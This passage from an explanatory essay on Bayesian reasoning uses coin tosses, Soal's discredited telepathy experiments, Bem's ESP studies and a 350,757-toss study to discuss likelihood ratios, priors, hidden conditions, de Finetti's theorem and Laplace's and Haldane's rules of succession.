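Another part of Brown's programme makes White's position look less secure. A woman named Khadisha received anonymous e-mails that correctly predicted the winners of five horse races. Brown had contacted 7,776 people, divided them into six groups, and told each group that a different horse would win a six-horse race. After each race, he dropped the people whose horse had lost and divided the rest into six groups again, until only Khadisha was left.

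Suppose she had wondered whether the sender was guessing for her alone or had written to thousands of people. Once she was receiving tips, her chance of five winners was 1 in 7,776 in either case, which is White's point. But she also knew that she had received tips. If the sender chose people at random, she was 7,776 times as likely to receive them with 7,776 recipients as with one. Together, her observations favoured a mass mailing over a single lucky recipient by 7,776 to 1.

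Bradley similarly argues that even if we could have existed only in this universe, it is more likely to exist if there are many. Friederich points out that White could reply that we need to explain why this universe permits life, not why it exists. The analogy with Khadisha is also imperfect, because she existed before Brown chose anyone, and we did not exist before our universe. Goff tries to remove this difference by imagining Jane, whose doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilise the egg she came from, and went ahead because he rolled a double six. Jane would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had done the same.

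Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) argue against Hacking and White in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. They find that, under the leading theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, life in our universe supports a multiverse, at least in an idealised setting. They also prove that any rule meeting a few reasonable conditions gives the same result. Friederich suspects that accepted standards of rationality may not settle the matter. With a coin, we can usually settle it by asking how we came to see these tosses.

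### Stopping at a chosen moment

Brown kept tossing until he got the result he wanted, which would have done no harm if he had shown every toss. Suppose a film shows all 2,000 tosses, of which 1,000 are heads, and stops after a run of ten heads. The plan to stop after such a run doesn't change the probability of any toss, and the tosser would stop at the same point in this sequence with either coin, so the plan cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The full film favours the fair coin over the 90 percent coin by about 4,400 decibels.

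The tosser's plan does affect a *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose a coin lands heads 19 times and then tails. If the tosser planned 20 tosses, a fair coin had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of landing heads at least 19 times. If the tosser planned to stop at the first tail, a fair coin had about a 1 in 524,000 chance of landing heads at least 19 times before it. The likelihood ratio between a coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time and a fair one is about 20,000 under both plans.

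Researchers who rely on p-values can mislead themselves by deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results so far. Understanding Uncertainty's *ESP and the significance of significance* (2011) explains that if only chance is at work and an experimenter keeps adding participants, the results are certain to look significant at some point, although it may take a very long time. The article discusses nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem on whether people can respond to events that haven't happened yet. In one, 150 students each made 36 choices between two pictures, and a random device then decided which picture had been correct. The students were right 51.7 percent of the time (p = 0.009). Some critics suspected that Bem had added participants until the results looked good or had left out unsuccessful experiments, but he firmly denied selecting favourable results.

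Even without such selection, the evidence is weaker than the p-value may suggest. If we treat the 5,400 choices as independent, the results are only about 23 times as likely under the best-fitting success rate as under a rate of 50 percent. Someone who had given the effect a one in a million chance beforehand should still think it very improbable.

It is much harder to produce a large likelihood ratio by choosing when to stop. Suppose someone with a fair coin plans to stop as soon as the tosses favour a 90 percent coin by 100 to 1. Every sequence that would make them stop is at least 100 times as probable with the 90 percent coin as with the fair one. With the 90 percent coin, the probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so with the fair coin they add up to at most 1/100. They therefore have at most a 1 percent chance of succeeding, however long they keep tossing.

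This guarantee requires the tosser to name the rival before starting. Someone who picks the best-fitting bias afterwards will eventually reach any ratio with a fair coin, though very slowly. The tosser must also report every session, because someone who tries a hundred times and describes only the success is doing what Brown did.

Stopping can also be evidence if the tosser knows something that the tosses don't show. If a gambler ends the game when somebody asks to examine the coin, we should consider that as well as the heads.

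### Mrs Stewart's card guessing

Reports can also be wrong because of mistakes or fraud. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, Jaynes discusses a famous series of experiments by Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman, in which Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Jaynes begins by saying that he wasn't there and can confirm only that somebody published a report.

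According to the report, Stewart made 37,100 guesses. By chance she should have got about 7,420 right, give or take 77, but she got 9,410. That is 25.4 percent instead of 20, and nearly 26 standard deviations above what chance predicts. If we compare chance with the hypothesis that telepathy gave her a 25.4 percent success rate, the likelihood ratio is about 10¹³⁶ in favour of telepathy, or 1,360 decibels. (The usual bell-curve approximation would make it over a hundred million times larger still, because it is unreliable so far from the average.)

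Selection among many subjects can't account for a number this large. *Soal-Goldney experiment*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, recounts that Soal had tested more than 160 people without success. A colleague then advised him to compare their guesses with the cards before and after the intended one, and Stewart was one of two people who seemed to do well. With 160 people scored in two new ways, there were about 320 opportunities for a high score by chance, but correcting for all of them would subtract only 25 decibels from the 1,360.

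Jaynes still doesn't believe in Stewart's telepathy, because chance and telepathy aren't the only possibilities. He calls the others "deception", a term that covers a hidden mirror, leaving out her bad days, inventing the whole experiment, and even honest recording errors. Many of these could have produced the reported score about as easily as telepathy could. If so, the score doesn't change the odds between deception and telepathy.

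Jaynes gives telepathy a prior probability of −100 decibels, or 1 in 10 billion. Suppose that all kinds of deception together have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and that deception and telepathy predict the score equally well.

| Evidence against chance (decibels) | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 20 million |
| 60 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |
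| 1,360 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |

As the results become more extreme, the probability of chance falls and the probability of deception rises by almost the same amount. The probability of telepathy rises a little at first, then stays at 1 in 10 million however many more correct guesses Soal reports.

Jaynes writes that such evidence has the opposite effect to the one its supporters want. It does convince us of deception, but in this calculation it also makes telepathy more probable than it was at the start. Telepathy would become less probable if the extreme score were much more likely under deception than under telepathy. That might be the case if real telepathy would be weak and unreliable while a cheat could produce any score. Laplace similarly observed that people who tell stories of miracles weaken the belief they hope to inspire, because their stories make it very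 probable that they are mistaken or lying.

### What happened to Soal's data

Investigators later found evidence of cheating in each of Soal's three best-known series, although the methods differed.

The first series, with a photographer named Basil Shackleton, ran from 1941 to 1943. Soal wrote out the lists of target numbers beforehand. Gretl Albert, who took part, said she had seen Soal changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. Christopher Scott and P. Haskell worked out how this would have affected the records. If Albert was right, the targets should include too many 4s and 5s, for example, and too few 1s where Shackleton had guessed 4 or 5, because Soal would have turned those misses into hits. Scott (1988) reports in *S.G. Soal* that they found the predicted effects in three of the 40 sittings, including the one where Albert had made her accusation.

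In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long strings of target digits in this series. Some of the repeats contained extra digits, which were nearly always hits.

The evidence about Stewart came later, from her records. Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* counts over 33,000 guesses under her usual test conditions. It reports that Markwick and the researcher Donald West began examining the records in 2000. Most of the surviving score sheets were altered copies that Soal had made years afterwards, some with crudely forged signatures. When Bateman saw one, he said his signature on it was forged. On the original sheets, some of the digits that counted as hits differed in ink or alignment from the rest. Markwick thinks Soal probably left some digits on his target list easy to change, then swapped Stewart's guess sheets for false ones that matched those places. This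 is an inference from the documents, since nobody reported seeing him do it.

In the third series, which began in 1955, Soal tested two 13-year-old cousins in Wales. People noticed that the boys were signalling to each other by coughing, sniffing and creaking a chair. The boys scored well in later tests, and Scott showed that a hidden whistle too high-pitched for adults to hear could have produced such results. West considers the case unproven.

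### What an experimenter must do

The results can convince a sceptic only if the total probability of all kinds of deception is lower than that of telepathy. More guesses from the same laboratory won't achieve this. Precautions against cheating by the person guessing reduce the probability of only that kind of deception. The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes Soal as saying in 1954 that he had not bothered with extremely strict precautions against fraud by the experimenters, because there was no point in experimenters doing experiments if nobody could trust them.

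With Jaynes's prior, a sceptic would need to think the chance of deception was below 1 in 10 billion. No single laboratory could plausibly offer that assurance, but several together might. If four laboratories each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false result, the chance that all four would do so would be 1 in a trillion. The laboratories would not be independent if they shared an experimenter or a faulty method, and they would also have to publish their failures. Soal rarely let others test Shackleton. The only other experimenter to test Stewart, Gaither Pratt in the United States, got chance results, though Stewart had reportedly lost her ability by then.

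It also helps to let doubters check for themselves. Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst announced a way of analysing signals that was orders of magnitude more precise than the standard one. At first other scientists didn't believe them, and Jaynes thought they would have accepted a claim of a 50 percent improvement more readily. He and Bretthorst won people over by giving away their computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on their own data.

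Sceptics are sometimes wrong. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. In 1803 a fall of meteorites at L'Aigle in France left fragments that scientists could examine for themselves, and Laplace was among those who changed their minds.

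## Listing the possible hidden conditions and their prior probabilities

Misreporting is only one way to end up with 19 heads in 20 tosses. We can find others by going through the process part by part and asking how each could have changed the results. Five things are worth checking in almost any process: the object, the person operating it, the surroundings, any effect of one trial on the next, and the record. For a strange series of blood tests, these would be the patient's blood, the nurse who drew it, the temperature of the laboratory, contamination carried over from one sample to another, and the labels on the tubes.

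For the coin, the list might begin like this:

| Where to look | Possible hidden conditions |
|---|---|
| The coin | Two heads, a bend, extra weight on one side |
| The tosser | Practised control of the landing, a wobbly toss that always starts heads up |
| The surroundings | A table on which the coin bounces or spins, a magnet under the table |
| Dependence between tosses | Each toss starts from the side that last landed up, or the tosser improves with practice |
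| The record | Tails left out, a toss misread |

It helps to list possible conditions generously, because if the true one is missing, the calculation will divide all the probability among the wrong ones, and nothing in the arithmetic will reveal the error. Jaynes (1994), in *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, warns that probability theory always gives an answer, even when necessary information is left out, whereas most of mathematics would give none.

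### Weighted and bent coins

A weighted coin is one of the weaker explanations, although most people would suspect it first. Suppose the extra weight moves the coin's centre of gravity towards one face. Apart from a little air resistance, nothing twists the coin in the air, so its angular momentum (the amount and direction of its spin) stays constant. The coin is also still symmetrical about its axis. Jaynes concludes that it tumbles exactly as an ordinary coin does, except that its centre of gravity, rather than its middle, follows the smooth arc through the air. If the tosser catches it, the weight does not affect which face is up.

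The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan reached the same conclusion in their 2002 article, *You Can Load a Die, But You Can't Bias a Coin*. A coin turning end over end has each face up for half of its flight, however its weight is distributed. A die rolls across a table before it stops, so uneven weight can affect which face ends up on top.

A coin that lands on a table is more like the die. While interned in Denmark during the Second World War, the mathematician John Kerrich experimented with a wooden disc that had lead on one side. He flicked it about a foot through the air onto a cloth-covered table. It landed wooden side up, which he counted as heads, 679 times in 1,000.

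Jaynes did a similar experiment in his kitchen with a small pickle jar lid whose centre of gravity is about an eighth of an inch off centre. He threw it about six feet up, let it fall on a linoleum floor, and called it "heads" when the inside faced up.

| How Jaynes tossed the lid | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wobbling, with heads on top throughout the flight | 100 | 99 |
| Wobbling, with tails on top throughout the flight | 50 | 0 |
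| Spinning on its edge before falling over | 100 | 0 |
| Turning end over end and bouncing | 100 | 54 |

The uneven weight determined the result only when the lid spun on its edge. The same lid gave nearly all heads, no heads, or about half, depending on how it was tossed, so it makes no sense to ask for the bias of the lid alone. Jaynes adds that an equal split between heads and tails doesn't prove that a coin is fair, because the way of tossing may have cancelled its bias.

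Bending a coin changes how it lands. Ben Motz and Jesse Goode made a set of progressively bent coins for *Bent Coins for a Twisted Mind* (2017). In 100 tosses each onto a soft mat, the most sharply bent coins clearly did not land heads half the time. In *How to create an unfair coin and prove it with math*, the last two coins in a similar set landed heads 27 times and 0 times in 100 tosses each. But a bend that strong is easy to see, so it is plausible only if nobody has looked at the coin.

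These experiments also show how large an effect each condition can have. Kerrich's disc, which had lead on one side, would give exactly 19 heads in about one of every 240 sets of 20 tosses. A fair coin would do so in one of every 52,000 sets, and something that gave 95 percent heads would do so in more than one of every three. The lead therefore explains a run of 19 heads in 20 tosses far better than a fair coin does, but it is still a poor explanation.

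### What the tosser can do

According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper and found that identical launches gave identical landings. The uncertainty in an ordinary toss comes from the human hand. Jaynes explains why that uncertainty usually produces an even chance. If a coin makes fifty turns before it lands, spinning it one percent faster adds half a turn and reverses the result. Launches that give heads and launches that give tails therefore alternate in narrow ranges, and an ordinary tosser's launches vary across many of these ranges.

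A skilled tosser can influence how a coin lands. Jaynes says that with practice, anyone who understands angular momentum can call every toss correctly. The tosser launches the coin so that it wobbles without turning over, which looks much like tumbling, and catches it with the palm at the right angle. Partial control takes little practice. In Vancouver, 13 trainee ear, nose and throat doctors practised for a couple of minutes and then tossed a coin 300 times each, trying for heads. All of them got more heads than tails, and the best got 68 percent, about the same as Kerrich's disc.

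Some techniques may bias a toss even when the tosser doesn't intend to cheat. Arun tossed coins high, with a strong spin, and caught them with a sharp slap. They landed on the side that had started face up in 117 of 173 tosses. Arun calls this conclusion preliminary, partly because the procedure changed during the experiment.

Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery had already predicted a much smaller effect of this kind in a 2007 paper. A thumb usually gives a coin some flat spin, like a pizza's, as well as turning it end over end, and the combination makes it wobble. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry. Picture an arrow sticking straight out of the face that starts on top. During the flight, the arrow circles around the fixed direction of the angular momentum, always at the same angle ψ to it. The starting face is up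 whenever the arrow points above the horizontal, which happens when

cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ > 0,

where θ is how far around its circle the arrow has gone. The second term is positive half the time and negative half the time. The first term is never negative, so it tilts the balance towards the starting side. If the tosser is equally likely to catch the coin at any point on the circle, the chance that it lands on its starting side is

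**p = 1/2 + (1/π) × arcsin(cot²ψ)**

for angles between 45° and 90°. A perfect end-over-end toss has an angle of 90°, and p is exactly 1/2. At 80° it is 51 percent, at 60° it is 61 percent, and below 45° the coin never turns over at all. From high-speed film of 27 ordinary tosses, Diaconis and his co-authors estimated an average of about 51 percent.

This is a bias towards the starting side, so heads and tails are still equally likely if the tosser chooses that side at random. It becomes a bias towards heads if every toss starts heads up. Even then, natural wobble could hardly account for 19 heads in 20. The formula gives a 95 percent chance of landing on the starting side only at an angle of about 45.2°, where the coin barely turns over, so the toss would be much closer to Jaynes's trick toss than to an ordinary one.

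### A test with 350,757 tosses

Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair?* that it takes about 250,000 tosses to distinguish 51 percent from 50 percent. This is a cautious figure, since the difference is already two standard errors after 10,000 tosses and reaches ten after 250,000. But older experiments were little help, even when they were long. Kerrich tossed an ordinary coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads, and the statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 tails in 24,000 tosses, but neither left a record of which side had started on top. People record what they think might matter, so they often have no data on a condition they left off the list.

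Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, collected 350,757 tosses for which they knew the starting side. The tossers were 48 people, nearly all of them co-authors, using 44 kinds of coin. Some were students working on bachelor's theses, 35 came to coin-tossing marathons that lasted up to 12 hours, and others answered a call on Twitter. Each person tossed in sequences of about 100, choosing the starting side of the first toss at random. They caught the coin, noted which side was up, and began the next toss from that side. They filmed themselves and repeated any toss in which they dropped the coin.

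The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.77 percent. The true same-side share has a 95 percent posterior probability of lying between 50.60 and 50.94 percent, a range called the 95 percent credible interval. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.01 percent, with a 95 percent credible interval of 49.85 to 50.18 percent.

The hidden condition lay with the tossers rather than the coins. Individual tossers' coins landed on the starting side between 48.7 and 60.1 percent of the time. Luck accounts for some of that spread, especially among people who made only a few thousand tosses. After allowing for luck, the researchers estimated that the same-side share varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The share of heads varied between coins by only 0.2 points. The likelihood ratio in favour of differences between people was about 3 × 10²⁴, while the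 evidence was 5.6 to 1 against coins differing in their tendency to land heads. The researchers could separate the effects of person and coin because several people had used most of the common coins.

These differences also affect how much we can learn from the experiment about people in general. The likelihood ratio for a same-side bias was 1.76 × 10¹⁷ when Bartoš and colleagues treated every toss as equally informative, but it fell to 2,359, or 34 decibels, when they allowed tossers to differ. That is still strong evidence, but a few people with a large bias can raise the average, and we would learn little about anyone else from ten thousand more tosses by one of them.

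It is less clear from the experiment whether wobble is the cause. The videos were too poor to measure wobble, though another researcher noticed that the people with the most extreme results had visibly worse technique. The bias started at about 51.5 percent and seemed to fade almost completely after 10,000 tosses, perhaps because practice made the tosses steadier, though Bartoš and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or loss of attention. The tossers also knew what the experiment was testing, so some could have influenced their results, but the team thinks this unlikely.

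The same-side bias is almost irrelevant to the run of 19 heads. If every toss started heads up and had a 50.8 percent chance of landing heads, the run would be only about 1.35 times as likely as with a fair toss.

### Setting the priors

Physics helps us work out how each condition would affect the tosses, but the condition's prior probability depends on where the coin and the tosser came from. The best starting point is a *base rate*, the share of comparable cases in which the condition was present. A factory may have years of records on faulty machines. Nobody keeps such records for two-headed coins, but breaking the guess into parts can help. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a trick coin, one in 50 of them would use it on this occasion, and half of those coins have two heads rather than two tails. The prior probability of a two-headed coin is then one in a million.

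Theory can also supply a prior for the size of an effect. Bartoš and colleagues had a model that predicted a same-side rate of about 51 percent, so their same-side hypothesis put nearly all its probability between 50 and 52 percent. Spreading the probability evenly from 50 to 100 percent would have put most of it on biases nobody expected.

Here are some illustrative priors for two situations. In one, a friend tosses a coin from their pocket, catches it each time, and tells you the results. In the other, a magician does this with their own coin in a video.

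| Hypothesis | Friend with pocket change | Magician with own coin |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coin and toss | 99.88% | 60% |
| Two-headed coin | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Tosser can make it land heads | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Coin with a strong bend | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Record leaves out tails | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Something else | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |

The list has no separate entry for a weighted coin. The magician may well own one, but it behaves like any other coin when tossed in the ordinary way and caught.

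Other people could reasonably choose different numbers, but the difference between the columns is much larger than most such disagreements. Switching from the friend to the magician shifts the odds between control and an ordinary toss by 35 decibels. If a tosser with control gets 95 percent heads, about 13 heads in a row would shift the odds by the same amount.

We can express any disagreement about a prior as a number of additional heads. A hundredfold change in the prior odds is 20 decibels. Each head adds 3 decibels of evidence for a two-headed coin over a fair one, so at most seven more heads make up the difference.

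| Prior probability of a two-headed coin | Heads in a row to reach even odds | Heads in a row to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 27 |

When the effect is weaker, settling the same disagreement takes more observations. For a tosser who gets 68 percent heads, each head adds only 1.3 decibels of evidence, so it takes 15 heads in a row to offset a hundredfold change in the prior. For a toss with a 50.8 percent chance of heads, it takes about 290 in a row.

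### Cromwell's rule

Under *Cromwell's rule*, we assign a probability of 0 only to what is logically impossible and a probability of 1 only to what is logically certain. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair breaks the rule, so no run of heads can change their mind. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

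People sometimes break the rule by accident. Jaynes describes someone who knows nothing about a coin, sees no reason to prefer any sequence of tosses to another, and so gives them all the same probability. This assignment rules out every bias and every dependence between tosses, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. All sequences are equally probable only if every toss has an even chance whatever happened before.

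Spreading probability evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1, as Richard Price did, gives some probability to any range of values but none to any single value, such as exactly 1/2 or exactly 1. After a thousand straight heads, this prior gives the next head a probability of 1,001/1,002 but still gives a probability of 0 to the coin having two heads. Anyone who considers a two-headed or perfectly fair coin possible should give that value some probability of its own and spread the rest. Bartoš and colleagues did this by giving half of their prior probability to a same-side bias of exactly zero.

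### Something else

The last line of the table of priors is the *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the listed explanations is true. Cromwell's rule requires it, because nobody can be certain that a list is complete. But it has no definite likelihood. To calculate one, we would have to average the probability of the data over all the unlisted explanations, weighting each by its prior, and we can't do that for explanations we haven't thought of.

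Without that likelihood, we can't strictly calculate the posterior probability of any listed hypothesis, because the total probability of the data includes the catch-all's share. We can still calculate the odds between any two listed hypotheses, since those odds don't depend on the catch-all. "Twenty to one for a two-headed coin over a fair one" is therefore a safer conclusion than "95 percent certain that the coin has two heads", which assumes there are no other possibilities. *Should you believe that this coin is fair?* finds that confidence in a fair coin depends entirely on which alternatives we consider appropriate, and gives a coin whose bias drifts over time as an example.

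One remedy is to replace part of the catch-all with a hypothesis that has a defined likelihood. For example, the hypothesis that the coin has an unknown constant bias, with every value equally probable, gives any particular sequence of 19 heads and one tail a probability of 1/420. Some of the catch-all's prior can be moved to this hypothesis, so that less of it remains on possibilities with no defined likelihood.

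We can ask how high the catch-all's likelihood would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example of the friend with pocket change, suppose that leaving out tails would produce the reported sequence 2 percent of the time. Multiplying by the prior of 1 in 1,000 gives 1 in 50,000. The catch-all has a prior of 1 in 10,000, so it would need a likelihood of 20 percent to match that. But even a mechanism that was certain to produce 19 heads and one tail would have only a 5 percent chance of producing the reported sequence, unless it made the tail more likely to land in that position, so we can probably set the catch-all aside here.

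If the ordinary coin were the only hypothesis on the list, the catch-all would need a likelihood of only 1 percent to become equally probable. Many unlisted explanations could give the observations a likelihood that high, so the coin, the tosser, the surroundings and the record would need another review.

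## Linking predictions to hidden conditions

Ann has tested a coin so thoroughly that she is certain every toss has an even chance of heads. Ben knows nothing about the coin and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally probable. Both give the next toss a 1/2 probability of heads, and their predictions differ only after they see a run. After five heads in a row, Ann still says 1/2, while Ben says 6/7.

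*The Ap Distribution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds a more extreme case. In our version, a third person, Cara, knows that the coin always lands the same way, but not which way. She also starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads, but after seeing one toss, she is certain of all the others.

| | Heads on the first toss | Heads on the first two tosses | Heads on the next toss, after one head | Heads on the next toss, after five heads |
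|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 50% | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| Cara | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A full description of what someone believes about a coin must include their probabilities for sequences of tosses as well as for a single toss.

### A probability distribution over probabilities

Jaynes described the difference with what he called the A_p distribution. Let A be the proposition that the next toss lands heads. The proposition A_p means that, whatever else you may have learned, the probability of A is p. Someone who isn't sure which A_p is true can spread their belief over the values of p. Ann puts all her belief on p = 1/2, Ben spreads his evenly from 0 to 1, and Cara puts half of hers on 0 and half on 1.

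The average of this distribution is the person's probability of heads on the next toss, which is 1/2 for all three. Its variance determines how much one toss will change that probability. For Ben the variance is 1/12, so his probability of two heads in a row is (1/2)² + 1/12 = 1/3. For Cara it is 1/4, so hers is 1/2. Ben can't predict whether the next toss will raise or lower his probability of heads. He thinks it is equally likely to rise to 2/3 or fall to 1/3, which average to his current 1/2.

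Readers of *The Ap Distribution* disagreed about whether the A_p distribution adds anything. Some pointed out that statistics textbooks use an unknown parameter in the same way, and for a coin A_p means "the bias is p". Another replied that Jaynes meant it for any proposition, including those about one-time events. On this view, a reasoner can forget the details of a large body of evidence and keep only the distribution, which records both the current probability and how easily new evidence would change it.

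That saving has a drawback when we care about hidden conditions, because we can't tell from Ben's distribution whether the coin or the tosser is responsible for a run of heads.

### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought people should assign probabilities only to things they could observe, which excludes a coin's unknown bias. He began with a judgement about the tosses themselves. Observations are *exchangeable* for someone if their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. HHT, HTH and THH must then be equally probable, as must any sequences of the same length with the same number of heads. An endless series is exchangeable if this holds for its first n tosses, however large n is.

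Independent tosses of a coin with a known bias are exchangeable, but tosses can be exchangeable without being independent. Ben gives HHT, HTH and THH the same probability, 1/12, so the order of heads and tails doesn't matter to him, yet every toss changes his forecast of the next.

De Finetti's theorem, which *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) dates to 1929 for two-valued observations such as coin tosses, connects this judgement to a hidden condition. If someone treats an endless series of tosses as exchangeable, there is exactly one prior μ over the bias such that, for every sequence of n tosses with h heads,

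**P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ bʰ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(b)**

The left-hand side is the probability the person gives to that sequence. On the right, bʰ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability the sequence would have if the tosses were independent and the coin had bias b. The term dμ(b) is the prior weight on b, and the integral averages this probability over every possible bias, using those weights. The prior can be smooth, like Ben's, or have all its weight on one or two points, like Ann's and Cara's.

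The theorem assumes only that the person judges the order of the tosses to be irrelevant. It shows that they are then reasoning as if the coin had an unknown bias and they had a prior over it.

Averaging over the possible values of a coin's unknown bias can never make heads less probable after another head, as in Laplace's example of a slightly uneven coin. To be consistent, a gambler who expects tails because heads has just come up must therefore believe that the order of the tosses matters or that the series is finite.

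### Why the theorem holds

Suppose we expect the coin to be tossed N times, far more than the n tosses we are interested in. If we knew that exactly K tosses would be heads, exchangeability would make every arrangement of those K heads equally probable. *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* identifies this as a key step in connecting exchangeability to draws from an urn. The first n tosses would then have the same probabilities as n draws without replacement from an urn with K balls marked "heads" and N − K marked "tails".

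Removing a few balls from a very large urn hardly changes the share of heads in it. If half the balls are heads, the chance of drawing two heads is 22.2 percent with 10 balls and 24.97 percent with 1,000. Putting the first ball back would make it 25 percent. So as N grows, the draws become closer to independent tosses of a coin with bias K/N. We don't know K, so we average over its possible values, and in the limit our beliefs about K/N become the prior over the bias. The unknown bias in the theorem is therefore the share of heads we would find if the tosses went on forever.

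The argument requires an infinite series of observations. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives a counterexample with two observations, exactly one of which is heads. HT and TH each have a probability of 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable, but no prior over a coin's bias could produce it. A coin with a bias strictly between 0 and 1 could land heads twice, and a coin with a bias of 0 or 1 would give the same result both times.

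We can make the formula work by allowing negative weights. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* shows that such weights exist for every finite exchangeable series. For the pair, a weight of 2 on the fair coin and −1/2 on each of the two-headed and two-tailed coins gives HH a total of 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as required. But a degree of belief can't be negative, so these weights are a way of calculating and not a prior.

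A finite series is better described as draws from an urn. According to *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory* (2023), Kendall proved that every finite exchangeable series is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose contents are uncertain. Cards dealt from a pack fit this description well.

For coins, the version that assumes an endless series of tosses is usually good enough. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that if n tosses belong to an exchangeable series of N, then some prior over the coin's bias gives the probability of every event involving those n tosses with an error of at most 4n/N. If we would consider order irrelevant in a series of 10,000 tosses, the error for the first 20 is at most 0.8 percentage points.

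### The rule of succession

The theorem leaves the prior open. With Ben's uniform prior, it leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which we can derive without calculus.

Throw a marker at random onto a line from 0 to 1, and let its position be the coin's bias. Then toss the coin by throwing a point at random onto the same line, counting it as heads if it lands to the left of the marker. If the marker is at 0.7, this happens 70 percent of the time, as it should. After n tosses, the marker and the n points divide the line into n + 2 gaps. Because we threw everything in the same way, the next point is equally likely to fall into any of them, whatever their widths turn out to be. If h points have landed to the left of the marker, there are h + 1 gaps on that side. The probability that the next toss is heads is therefore

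**(h + 1)/(n + 2)**

For 19 heads in 20 tosses, 20 of the 22 gaps are to the left of the marker, so the rule gives 20/22, or 90.9 percent. That is below the observed 95 percent because Ben started with no lean towards heads, and his starting view still affects the estimate after 20 tosses.

Laplace most famously applied the rule of succession to the sunrise. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands why the sun rises. Critics often leave out this remark, in which Laplace concedes their main point that the rule is only for someone who knows nothing but the count.

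Even for someone that ignorant, it is unclear why the prior should be uniform over the bias rather than over something that determines the bias. In the wobbling toss, for example, the chance of landing on the starting side depends on the angle ψ. If we treat every chance from 50 to 100 percent as equally probable, we give even odds that the chance is above 75 percent. If we instead treat every angle from 45° to 90° as equally probable, we give even odds that the chance is below 55.5 percent. Both priors seem to express ignorance, but they lead to very different forecasts.

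For an ordinary coin, the rule's forecasts also change too quickly. After a single head, it gives a 67 percent chance of another, which nobody would accept for a coin from their own pocket. Someone might instead be 99 percent sure that the coin is exactly fair and give the remaining 1 percent to an unknown bias. One head would raise their forecast only to 50.2 percent, while 19 heads in 20 tosses would raise it to 89 percent. The rule's forecast is therefore roughly right after the run but much too high after a single head.

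### Haldane's repair

A deeper objection is that the uniform prior gives general laws, such as "this coin always lands heads", a probability of zero, as we saw with the two-headed coin. This affects long forecasts. If the first n tosses are all heads, the probability that the next m will be too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls towards zero as m grows, however large n is. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 favourable cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable. By the same reasoning, the sun in Laplace's example has only an even chance of rising every day for the next 5,000 years.

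De Morgan defended the result as what follows from counting alone, a minimum that other knowledge could raise. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys objected that it "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, credit the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane with the first specific alternative, in 1932. Its simplest version gives the law "always heads" a prior probability of 1/2 and spreads the other half evenly over every bias. After n heads in a row, the law made the run certain, while the uniform prior gave it a probability of 1/(n + 1). The odds on the law are therefore n + 1 to 1. Averaging the two forecasts gives a probability of heads on the next toss of

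(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 3)/(n + 2).

The chance of an exception is now 1/(n + 2)² instead of 1/(n + 2). After 19 straight heads, that is 1 in 441, compared with 1 in 21 under Laplace's rule. The effect on long forecasts is much greater. In De Morgan's example, the chance that all 1,000 further cases will be favourable rises from 9 percent to 99 percent.

The repair depends on the prior of 1/2, which is high for most laws. A smaller prior only delays the result, since every confirming case still raises the law's odds. But one tail among the 20 tosses would make "always heads" false, and Haldane's rule would then give the same 90.9 percent as Laplace's.

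### Beta priors

The uniform distribution belongs to a family called *beta distributions*. The density of a beta prior at b is proportional to bᵅ⁻¹(1 − b)ᵝ⁻¹, where α and β are positive numbers, and α = β = 1 gives the uniform prior. After h heads in n tosses, the forecast is

**(h + α)/(n + α + β)**

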